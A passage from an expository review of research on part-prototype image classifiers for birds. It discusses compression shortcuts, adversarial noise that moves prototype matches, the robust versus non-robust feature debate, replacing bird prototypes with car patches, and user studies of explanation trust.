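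The second remedy adds a linear layer after training. The layer initially passes vectors through unchanged, and two steps then alternate ten times. One step trains a classifier to predict the compression setting from the layer's output. The other trains the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The layer's loss also pushes apart vectors with the same setting and keeps each vector close to its original. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, with chance levels calculated from the number of possible answers.

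| Measure | No remedy | Altered training images | Added layer | Both | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression setting read correctly | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% | 16.7% |
| Resizing read correctly | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% | 33.3% |
| Manufacturer read correctly | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Aperture read correctly | 11.9% | 11.1% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Distraction by compression (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
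| Distraction by resizing (points) | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Distraction by camera type (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | – |
| Content recognised correctly | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% | – |

Each remedy alone removed between a third and two-thirds of most kinds of distraction, and the two together nearly eliminated distraction by compression. The added layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, although its training used only compression labels. The remedies lowered this network's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although Stojnić and colleagues write that the remedies do not sacrifice performance. On larger ready-made encoders, the added layer left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

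Classifiers could still read the traces with accuracy well above chance in every column. For the added layer, the drop in accuracy overstates how much information was removed. If a linear layer doesn't erase any direction completely, another linear layer can undo it, so a classifier with enough training could recover what it read before. But the added layer does change the distances between vectors, which a prototype's score depends on. In a ProtoPNet, such a layer would probably have to be kept fixed, because further training on the birds could reverse its effect.

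Altering the training images might reduce accuracy more on birds than on ImageNet, since colour and fine feather patterns help distinguish species. It is also unclear why this remedy works. Ramos and colleagues trained a vision-language encoder with and without such alterations and found that the alterations greatly reduced traces of processing. But SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, encodes less about compression than others do, even though it was trained without heavy alterations.

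### Where in the network a shortcut sits

The methods that removed orange squares and colour charts acted on the prototypes or the final weights. Whether that is enough depends on where in the network the shortcut forms. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied where shortcuts form in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, using ordinary classifiers and visible cues.

They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained one copy on clean images and another on images in which a cue nearly always matched the label. They also trained hybrids, which shared their early blocks with one copy and whose later blocks were trained on the other kind of data. A hybrid's errors on clean test images indicate which blocks the damage came from.

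One of the datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds on land or water backgrounds. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 2.1% of the clean test images after clean training, and 18.2% after training in which almost every background matched the label. In one hybrid model, only the final layer was trained on the images with matching backgrounds, and the error hardly rose. The final layer made little use of the background because the features it received did not encode it in an easily usable form.

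In the opposite hybrid, the first five blocks came from the network with the shortcut, and only the final layer was trained on clean images. This removed about two-thirds of the added error. About 5 points remained because the earlier blocks no longer supplied everything the clean network relied on to recognise the birds. In the comparable tests on all three datasets and four architectures, retraining the final layer on clean images removed between 67% and 88% of the added error.

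No single block accounted for the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget the useful features. But in the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the fourth and fifth blocks contributed over 60% of the encoding, so "shallow" here only means roughly "before the final layer".

Compression traces also appear early. Stojnić and colleagues tested for them after each of the five blocks of a ResNet-50 and could already detect them well after the second. After ordinary ImageNet training, the traces became harder to detect in the deeper blocks, but after training with a strong planted link between compression and class, they became easier to detect through to the last block. A ProtoPNet compares vectors from the end of its backbone, so with an ordinary backbone those vectors contain weaker but still detectable traces. If compression then correlates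 with species in the bird photographs, further training could strengthen the traces again.

A repair made only at the prototype layer is therefore likely to be incomplete. Retraining the final layer with clean images still left some of the damage in place, and neither Proto-RSet nor the repair of PIP-Net uses such images. As with the hip X-rays, repairs at the prototype layer can't restore features that the backbone has lost. The size of the effect in a part-prototype network is unknown, because comparing patches with prototypes differs from applying a single linear layer.

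### Testing whether prototypes inherit the traces

None of these three studies tested a part-prototype network. Prototypes plausibly inherit the traces, because ProtoPNet starts from the same kinds of backbones and projection copies whatever a latent vector encodes. But further training on birds, or the shorter vectors that ProtoPNet compares, could remove traces that don't help distinguish species.

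Researchers could first check whether compression settings or cameras differ between species in CUB-200-2011. With about 6,000 training photographs and 200 species, Cramér's V would be around 0.18 by chance alone, so they would have to compare the measured value with the value for randomly shuffled species labels.

The researchers could then adapt the distraction test to prototypes. They could recompress the photographs from which ProtoPNet took its prototypes at quality 75 and again at quality 95, run both copies through the unchanged trained network, and store two versions of every prototype. They would classify each test photograph twice, first with only its own species' prototypes matching its compression, then with only the other species' prototypes matching it. The difference in accuracy would show how much compression distracts the prototypes of a network trained without a planted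 cue.

Researchers could test whether the sensitivity comes from the pretrained backbone by repeating the test with a backbone whose pretraining included colour changes, blurring and greyscale. If distraction fell, at least part of it came from the original pretraining. If it didn't, the network may have learned the traces from the bird photographs, or the bird training may have cancelled the benefit of the new pretraining. PIP-Net's prototypes are channels rather than copies of patches, so it would need a different version of the test, such as comparing its presence scores for two copies of the same test photograph.

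The effect would probably be much smaller than the drop of more than 30 points after training with planted compression. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored only 2.7 points lower on ImageNet in the worst arrangement than in the best. The effect could be larger for birds, because many species look alike and a small change in similarity is enough to make the model choose the wrong one.

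## Small perturbations that move a prototype match to another body part

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet with a signal that, unlike compression and camera traces, does not occur in ordinary photographs. They calculated a faint noise pattern for one photograph and added it, which made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's belly. The predicted species stayed correct. This Head on Stomach experiment, as they call it, tests the left-to-right half of their condition for interpretability, which says that patches that the network scores as similar should also look similar to a person.

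The three networks had the same backbones and settings as in the JPEG experiment, but they were trained on clean photographs that contained no planted cue.

### How the noise works

The researchers take a test photograph that the network classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as the head. Let S be the grid positions where this prototype scores highest, and T the positions where they want it to match instead, such as the belly. Write s_k(x + δ) for the prototype's similarity score at position k after they add the noise δ to the photograph x. They search for the noise that makes this difference as large as possible:

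(1/|T|) · Σ_{k in T} s_k(x + δ) − (1/|S|) · Σ_{k in S} s_k(x + δ)

This is the average score on the belly minus the average score on the head. For example, if the head scores 5 and the belly 1, the difference is −4. If the noise lowers the head's score to 2 and raises the belly's to 6, the difference becomes +4 and the heat map peaks on the belly.

The researchers allow no colour value of any pixel to change by more than 8/255, because without a limit the search could paint a head on the belly. A digital image usually stores three colour values per pixel, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255, so each can change by at most 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The noise covers only the patches at S and T, and the researchers describe it as imperceptible.

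The search uses projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking image classifiers. For each colour value, the program works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the difference, then moves it 2 steps in that direction. It cuts back any change that exceeds the limit and repeats the whole process 40 times. This requires access to the network's internals.

The formula doesn't involve the label. Only a prototype's highest score counts, so the head prototype in the invented example contributes 6 points instead of 5, and its species loses nothing. Other prototypes may shift and change the label, but Hoffmann and colleagues included only photographs that the network classified correctly both before and after the noise was added. The correct labels therefore partly result from this selection and don't show how often the noise leaves a label unchanged.

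The misplaced matches in the published examples are strong. The researchers regard a score of 4 or more as very high for these networks, and in one example the head prototype scored higher on the belly than it had on the head. A user would see the right species and a strong match, but the comparison would make no sense.

### How often a match could be moved

Hoffmann and colleagues measured a success rate for the two ResNet backbones on 200 randomly chosen test photographs that the network classified correctly. They repeated the measurement after adversarial training, which teaches the network to label training images correctly despite added harmful noise. The table also gives each network's accuracy on the whole test set, with and without noise designed to change the label.

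| Backbone | Training | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, noise aimed at the label | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

For each photograph, the researchers took the five prototypes with the highest scores and tried to move each one to an arbitrary new position. A move succeeded if the prototype then scored higher at the new position than at the old one. The photograph counted as a success if any of the five moves succeeded.

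This is a generous rule. If the five attempts were independent, a success rate of 65% per prototype would be enough to reach 99.5% per photograph, and 41% would be enough for 93.0%. The new position could also be next to the old one, so a match that moved from the head to the neck would count. A move could also succeed with a weak match at the new position, because the noise lowers the score at the old position as well as raising it at the new one. The rates show that matches are easy to move, but not how often a head prototype matches a belly with a high score.

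Adversarial training reduced the success rates by about two-thirds. Hoffmann and colleagues had been unsure it would help, because it teaches a network to keep its labels stable and the labels had not been the problem. They used a fast version that calculates the noise in a single step, with the same limit of 8/255, and trained for ten passes through the training data.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points with ResNet-18 and 20.8 with ResNet-34. Random compression, the paper's remedy for the JPEG cue, had barely reduced it by comparison. Few people would accept a bird classifier that is wrong more than 40% of the time to get explanations that an attacker can still disrupt in about three photographs out of ten. The comparison may also slightly overstate how much adversarial training helps, because each network's 200 photographs came from those it classified correctly,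 and the adversarially trained networks may have got mostly the easier ones right.

### Sensitivity is not the same as use

The experiment shows that a high similarity score does not guarantee a visible resemblance, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs. In the JPEG experiment, the networks had learned to use compression, and their accuracy fell sharply without it. Here, the noise was found by searching for a pattern that would move one prototype's match in one photograph, and such noise may never occur naturally. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising" and consider the JPEG result more relevant to practitioners.

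Optimised noise can change a score far more than random noise of the same strength. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score raises it by 4.8, whereas choosing each direction at random typically changes it by only about 0.09, some 55 times less. A real network is not a weighted sum of pixels, but it can behave somewhat like one over small changes, so it can be extremely sensitive to a pattern that almost never occurs by chance.

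The experiment applies to ordinary photographs only if the patterns that fool a network are also ones it uses when nobody is trying to fool it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for this. Adversarial examples are images with small changes designed to make a network make a mistake.

### Robust and non-robust features

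Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They work with two classes, whose labels y are +1 and −1. With E for the average over all images, a feature is useful if it goes with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds under the worst noise within the limit:

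E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature correlates positively with the label on average, but the worst noise makes that correlation negative. For example, a feature with an average correlation of 0.8 that noise can lower by 0.1 is robust. One with an average of 0.3 that noise can lower by 0.5 ends up at −0.2, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks therefore learn both kinds, and that an attacker flips the non-robust ones.

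Their main experiment teaches a network from images that look mislabelled. It used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes such as dogs and birds:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. They added faint noise to each training image so that this network assigned it to a different class. For CIFAR-10, the limit on the total change works out at about 2 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value if the noise is evenly spread.
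3. They relabelled the image with the new class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "frog".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on untouched photographs with the right labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Noise towards a random class, with that class as the label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
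| Noise towards the next class in the list, with that class as the label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned only what is visible in those training images would get the test images wrong. Every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", so such a network would call an untouched dog a frog. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images and gave the right answer on 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the noise that also occurs in ordinary pictures of frogs.

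As a check, the researchers instead generated the noise with an adversarially trained network, which should make little use of non-robust features. The new network then classified 5.8% of the test images correctly and gave the shifted answer on 65.5%.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For every training image, they took another image at random and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. An ordinary network trained on the altered images classified 85.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 48.2% under an attack that reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 4.5%. When they repeated this with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one, accuracy was 87.7% without the attack and 0.8% with it.

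Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations can't be "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". If this applies to ProtoPNet, the problem in the Head on Stomach experiment would also affect clean photographs, where the head prototype would match the head partly because of faint patterns that nobody can see.

### Objections and replies

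Much of the criticism appeared in the online journal *Distill*, with a reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They frame the question as sensitivity versus reliance. An attack might exploit a quirk that is useless for classifying real images, or a feature that the network relies on. A network trained only on such quirks would fail on ordinary test images, so they argue that the relabelling experiment is evidence of reliance.

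Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the noise might carry faint traces of ordinary, visible features. If the labels are random, the shape of a dog says nothing about the label, so even a very slight dog-like tint added by the noise becomes informative. He trained a simple linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only features that he could prove were robust. With random labels it reached 23.5% on the ordinary test set, so leakage could explain part of the result. With the next-class labels it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh accepts that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the accuracy in that version. (He sets his 23.5% against a total of 88%, but the published CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so the possible share is larger than his comparison suggests.)

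Wallace (2019) reports in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the noise isn't needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images, with the wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test set correctly. Wallace explains both results as distillation, in which the labels one network assigns pass on what it has learned to another. Even wrong labels can carry a lot of useful information. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the new network may learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true.

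Engstrom and colleagues accept that distillation occurs, but answer that it can only pass on features the first network has. If those features were useless on real images, the second network would do badly. This seems right, though Wallace's result weakens the original argument a little. High test accuracy after training on wrong labels is less strange than it first appears, so the argument has to depend mainly on the next-class experiment, in which the visible content is systematically misleading.

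*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raises the objection that matters most for prototypes. Nakkiran looked for noise that fools one network but not ten others trained on the same task. This noise fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Noise from ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Both kinds of noise were limited to 8/255 per colour value, as in the Head on Stomach experiment.

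Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment. With ordinary noise, the new network gave the right answer on 23.7% of the test images and the shifted answer on 40.4%. With his noise, it gave the right answer on 2.5% and the shifted answer on 75.9%. His noise worked as an attack, but the new network learned almost nothing about real images from it.

He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule separates the two kinds of image even after large changes. Yet a network trained until it memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Stopping after one epoch gave a robust network, which showed that overfitting had caused the weakness.

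Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will therefore not remove the problem. The two positions are fairly close, since both accept that some attacks exploit useful features and others exploit quirks. Showing that an attack works does not establish which of the two it exploits.

Nakkiran considers the definitions of robust and non-robust features vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all real images and differs only when someone tampers with them. Goh raises a related case, a feature that adds together a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this case but answer that their experiments rule it out as an explanation, since noise could flip only the useless part and a new network would learn nothing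 useful from it.

A prototype's similarity score could easily be a mixture of this kind. It might depend on head shape in every ordinary photograph but also have a fragile component that hardly varies until someone optimises noise against it. Such a prototype would fail the Head on Stomach test badly and still be a reasonable guide to clean photographs.

### Useful patterns or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help when a network learns without labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 in the same way as Ilyas and colleagues, then trained networks on them by four methods: ordinary supervised training, matching altered views of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. For each method, they divided the accuracy from each altered dataset by the accuracy from the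 original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Non-robust features worked well in supervised training but poorly with other training methods, so the researchers call them "paradigm-wise shortcuts" rather than real features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different supervised networks but badly between training methods. The way the non-robust dataset was built may explain part of this, since it contains whatever features one supervised network had extracted, and other methods may need different ones. However, robust features taken from a supervised network remained useful to other methods in the same test.

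This criticism gives little reassurance about ProtoPNet. Its training is supervised, so it can still learn a pattern that predicts the label only under supervised training and put that pattern into its prototypes. A backbone trained without labels would not necessarily be safer, because Li, Wang and colleagues found that such networks have non-robust features of their own.

A supervised network trained on a robust dataset classified only about 12% of the images correctly under a stronger attack, with a limit of 4/255 per colour value. The weakness of neural networks therefore can't lie entirely in the data, and cleaning the training photographs would probably not be enough to stop prototypes from moving.

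Philosophical work on the dispute suggests that the choice between real pattern and random noise leaves out artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch although the horn itself doesn't change. A listener who knows why can use the drop to estimate the train's speed, but others may wrongly conclude that the horn changed. Non-robust features might likewise be predictive but produced partly by the network's design or training. They might also be real patterns that people can't sense, like the extra colours some animals see in a bird's plumage. One way to find out is to check whether a feature appears under several different methods, and by that standard Li, Wang and colleagues' results favour the artefact view.

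Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled how far non-robust features explain networks' vulnerability to small perturbations. *Ignition Phase* (2025) assumes that networks are vulnerable mainly because they rely too much on these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats this explanation as incomplete and separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) models non-robust features as individually weaker but more numerous than robust ones. Its artificial data have this property by design, so it can't show that real photographs have it.

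*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images, where Hoffmann and colleagues expected nonsensical explanations to be harder to notice than in pictures of birds. It defines a feature as non-robust if a small change makes it indicate a different class, and compares saliency maps from a robust and a non-robust classifier of organ images. The robust classifier's map follows the anatomy more closely, so a doctor would presumably prefer it, but this doesn't show which classifier is more accurate.

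*Natural Jammers* (2026) most directly addresses whether non-robust features can mislead a standard network on ordinary, unaltered photographs. It identifies test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones. Such a set proves little, because two networks with different errors will always disagree on some images, and the weaker one will be right on a few of them. The paper also reports causal evidence for a mechanism it calls "Spectral–Spatial Locking". If that evidence holds up, it would better support the claim that such features affect decisions without an attacker.

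### What would settle it for prototypes

The bird networks' 20-point loss of accuracy after adversarial training could have several explanations. The networks may have been relying on non-robust features. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, adversarial training discourages a network from using such features, so accuracy should fall by roughly the amount they contributed. The noise may also have hidden useful detail, because bird species often differ in fine, low-contrast feather patterns that an expert can see but that noise of 8/255 can blur. Training on noisy images is also harder, and ten epochs may have been too few.

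Researchers could adapt the relabelling experiment to answer the question. They could cut heads and bellies out of bird photographs, add noise that makes each belly match a head prototype and each head match a belly prototype, and swap the labels to fit the new matches. They would then train a fresh network on these patches and test it on clean ones. If it classified clean heads as heads, the noise would have to contain patterns that ordinary heads also contain, and the original prototype would probably use them too. If it classified clean heads as bellies, it would have learned from the visible shapes, and the noise would look more like the quirks that Nakkiran found.

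## Bird classifiers that use pictures of cars as prototypes

Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues, who changed the photographs in the Head on Stomach experiment, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototypes. In *Birds look like cars*, they replaced every prototype in trained bird classifiers with a piece of a car photograph, readjusted the final layer and tested the networks on birds again. The best of these networks still classified 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% when it had bird prototypes, even though its explanations now compared birds with car parts.

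### Swapping the prototypes

The classifiers were ProtoViTs, a design from *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024). The backbone is a transformer that cuts the image into small squares and computes a latent vector for each. A prototype consists of up to four vectors that have to match neighbouring squares. The match score is the sum of the cosine similarities, scaled so that a perfect match scores 4. The network has 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species in CUB-200-2011.

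ProtoViT normally projects its prototypes onto training photographs of their own species, as ProtoPNet does. Baniecki and Biecek trained networks with three backbones in this way and then made the swap:

1. They ran 8,144 photographs from Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, through the trained backbone.
2. For each prototype, they found the car photograph with the highest similarity score, and the squares that produced this score.
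3. They replaced the prototype's vectors with the vectors of those squares.
4. They trained the final layer on the bird photographs for ten more epochs, so that its weights suited the new prototypes.

They also did this with 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird that they had not found in CUB-200-2011, such as hens, vultures and king penguins. The classifiers had not been trained to recognize these birds, but their backbones probably had, because the photographs came from ImageNet's training set and all three backbones were pretrained on ImageNet.

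A simpler version of the experiment changed only the photographs used for projection during training. ProtoViT takes a species' prototypes from photographs with that species' label, so the researchers gave each photograph of a car or unseen bird a random species label. The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary bird test set over five runs.

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Unseen birds, random labels | Unseen birds, nearest match | Cars, random labels | Cars, nearest match |
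|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

Replacing the prototypes with their nearest matches from pictures of cars lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points for the smallest network and by 2.5 and 1.5 points for the other two. For those two, using unseen birds as replacements was hardly better than using cars.

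Baniecki and Biecek note that 85.7% is almost the same as the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues published for this backbone with bird prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek's own figure of 87.2% is a fairer comparison, because the same people trained both models in the same way. By that comparison, the loss of 1.5 points is small but probably real, since results varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs.

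The swap needs full access to the network and depends on projection, which PIP-Net does not use. The paper's other experiments suggest that PIP-Net's explanations can still hide a trigger that someone has deliberately planted in the network.

### Blue birds and blue cars

Many of the published matches seem to follow colour. For the lazuli bunting, the prototype that contributed most matched blue feathers with a blue part of a car. Red parts of birds matched red parts of cars, and one prototype appeared to respond to orange in both. Another matched black wings with black car doors, and a third matched a black head with a dark car window.

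Other matches are harder to describe. One prototype matched birds' bellies with a headlight. For the least auklet, the most important match paired the bird's eye with a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4, or an average cosine of 0.81. A person might notice that both are round and shiny, but would be unlikely to call them the same thing. For the Bohemian waxwing, Baniecki and Biecek saw no resemblance between the prototypes and the matching patches.

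The researchers describe the colour matches as shortcuts, but their examples are only weak evidence for that. The paper shows a handful of the 2,000 prototypes, and the researchers did not change the colour of a bird or a car to see whether the score changed. They warn that their reading of the matches is "only a biased approximation" of what the network learned. Colour is also a legitimate way to recognise many birds, such as the male lazuli bunting, which is blue.

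### How the accuracy could survive

The backbone had learned to tell bird species apart before the swap and did not change afterwards. If its latent vectors separate the species well, the final layer may need only a large and varied set of reference vectors to compare them with, regardless of what the reference pictures show.

In an invented two-dimensional example, a bird patch has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and its cosine similarity to a prototype at (0, 1) is 0.6. Two car prototypes, at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then replace that prototype, and the patch's similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.96. The old prototype equals 1.25 times the second car prototype minus 0.75 times the first, so a final layer with those weights recovers the original score exactly, since 1.25 × 0.96 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

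The same works with more numbers. Let u be a latent vector of length 1 and P a matrix with one prototype of length 1 in each row, so the list of scores is s = Pu. If P contains at least as many independent prototypes as u has numbers, then

u = (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀs

The final layer can then reproduce any weighted sum of the numbers in u by weighting the scores in s. Latent vectors in these backbones have a few hundred numbers, and ProtoViT has 2,000 prototypes, so there are more than enough scores to do this.

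A real ProtoViT is more constrained than this. It keeps only the best match for each prototype, so different scores can come from different squares, and training penalises weights between a prototype and other species. Still, there are signs of such mixing. For the pine grosbeak, the two closest car prototypes had contradictory weights. ProtoViT also subtracts a vector for the whole image from each square's vector, so even a match on a wing depends on the rest of the photograph.

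Results for the plain backbones also suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the backbone. According to *ProtoPFormer* (2022), which introduced another transformer-based prototype network, the three backbones without prototypes classify 80.6%, 84.3% and 84.0% of the birds correctly, in the order of the table. With car prototypes, accuracy was 2.8 points lower for the first, 0.7 lower for the second and 1.7 higher for the third. The training differed, so small differences mean little, but a ProtoViT with car prototypes seems to be about as accurate as a network with no prototypes.

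The final layer cannot compensate for just any set of prototypes, though, as the results with random labels show. With random labels, each prototype had only about 41 car photographs to choose from instead of 8,144, so its replacement was usually further from the original. Accuracy was 6.5 to 11.2 points lower than with the nearest match, even though training adjusted the final layer in this version too. (The networks with the nearest match had ten more epochs of adjustment, which may explain a little of the difference.)

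Unseen birds also did 6.6 to 9.0 points better than cars when the labels were random, even with only about ten bird photographs per species to choose from. The backbone evidently represents bird parts as more similar to other bird parts than to car parts, on average. Cars do as well as unseen birds only when the best match for each prototype can be picked from thousands of photographs.

To help separate the final layer's contribution from that of the matching, researchers could replace the prototypes with random vectors, readjust the final layer in the same way and measure accuracy on the birds. If accuracy stayed near 85%, the backbone and final layer alone would be enough, and the resemblance between blue feathers and blue paint would not explain the accuracy. If it fell well below the 69% to 77% reached by cars with random labels, even poorly matched car patches would be contributing something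 that random vectors do not.

Baniecki and Biecek do not report such a control, and no one else seems to have published one for ProtoViT. They did measure accuracy before and after adjusting the final layer, with different proportions of prototypes replaced, and accuracy fell as the proportion rose. They conclude that the influence of similarity needs to be separated from that of the final weights.

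### Accuracy and the displayed pictures

The swap shows that high accuracy does not guarantee that the pictures in a network's explanations make sense. A network that compares birds with cars gets nearly the same test results as one that compares birds with other birds. Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection doesn't rule this out, since it only concerns whether the predicted label stays the same.

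Car prototypes also weaken an argument for projection. Ma and colleagues criticise networks that skip this step, including ProtoPFormer, because their prototypes have no well-defined picture and nobody can know exactly what each one represents. A car prototype has a well-defined picture, since it is the exact vector of squares in a real photograph, but it tells the user very little about why the network recognised a bird.

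Baniecki and Biecek go further and call prototype networks "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment shows that a misleading set of prototypes can replace a sensible one, but the sensible set may still have been informative before the swap, so this doesn't establish their claim for an ordinary ProtoViT. The backbone's bird training also included no cars, so that training didn't teach it to tell a black wing from a black car door. A network can therefore confuse birds with cars and still compare birds with each other reasonably.

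In networks that nobody has tampered with, higher accuracy may be a sign of better prototypes. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* compared networks on five convolutional backbones and found that the more accurate ones generally had prototypes that stayed on the same body part from one photograph to the next and when noise was added. Accuracy was also higher for species with a larger share of consistent prototypes. A better backbone could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that good prototypes cause high accuracy. The paper's prototype scores also measure only where a prototype matches, so a prototype showing a car window would score well if it always matched black heads.

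Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. These networks first predict concepts that people have labelled, such as wing colour, then use them to predict the class. Nobody could swap the concepts for car parts in the same way, but Baniecki and Biecek don't test these models. A network also may not use a named concept as a person would. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, mention earlier work in which the learned concepts didn't match the real ones.

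### What people believe when they see an explanation

A picture of a car would presumably make most users of a bird classifier suspicious, but an explanation may show only a small patch, and a black patch from a car door can look much like one from a wing. Baniecki and Biecek argue that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs and overlook evidence against them, then helps to hide the problem. A prototype explanation encourages this bias by presenting two patches side by side as a match, so viewers look for something the patches share and usually find it.

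Baniecki and Biecek did not test this on viewers, but Kim and colleagues had already studied how people respond to ordinary prototype explanations. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, and GradCAM and BagNet, two methods that explain predictions with heat maps.

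In the agreement task, participants saw a bird photograph, one prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions with their explanations and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly.

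| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct one of four picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They were slightly better at separating right from wrong predictions with ProtoPNet than with the other methods, with a gap of 19.6 points between the first two columns. With ProtoTree the gap was only 3.2 points. Participants did not seem to have trouble with the tree itself, as they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree.

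Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but no group saw the predictions without explanations, so the results don't show how much of the misplaced belief came from the explanations. The researchers left this group out because, with the species names hidden, it would have had no relevant information. But it would have shown how often people trust a computer's answer by default.

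Participants also said that, to be preferred, a network without explanations would have to be more accurate by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as driving. Both figures are larger than the drop in accuracy for the two bigger ProtoViTs when they used pictures of cars as prototypes.

### Whether people see the same similarity

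Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's similarity scores.

The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable between photographs, so the researchers used a rank correlation, which was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12). They report no significant negative correlation and conclude that human and model similarity differ, which suggests that a negative value would have meant agreement, perhaps because the best match had rank 1. The p-values are consistent with only ten data points, presumably the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.63 to be significant, so −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement that the study was too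 small to confirm.

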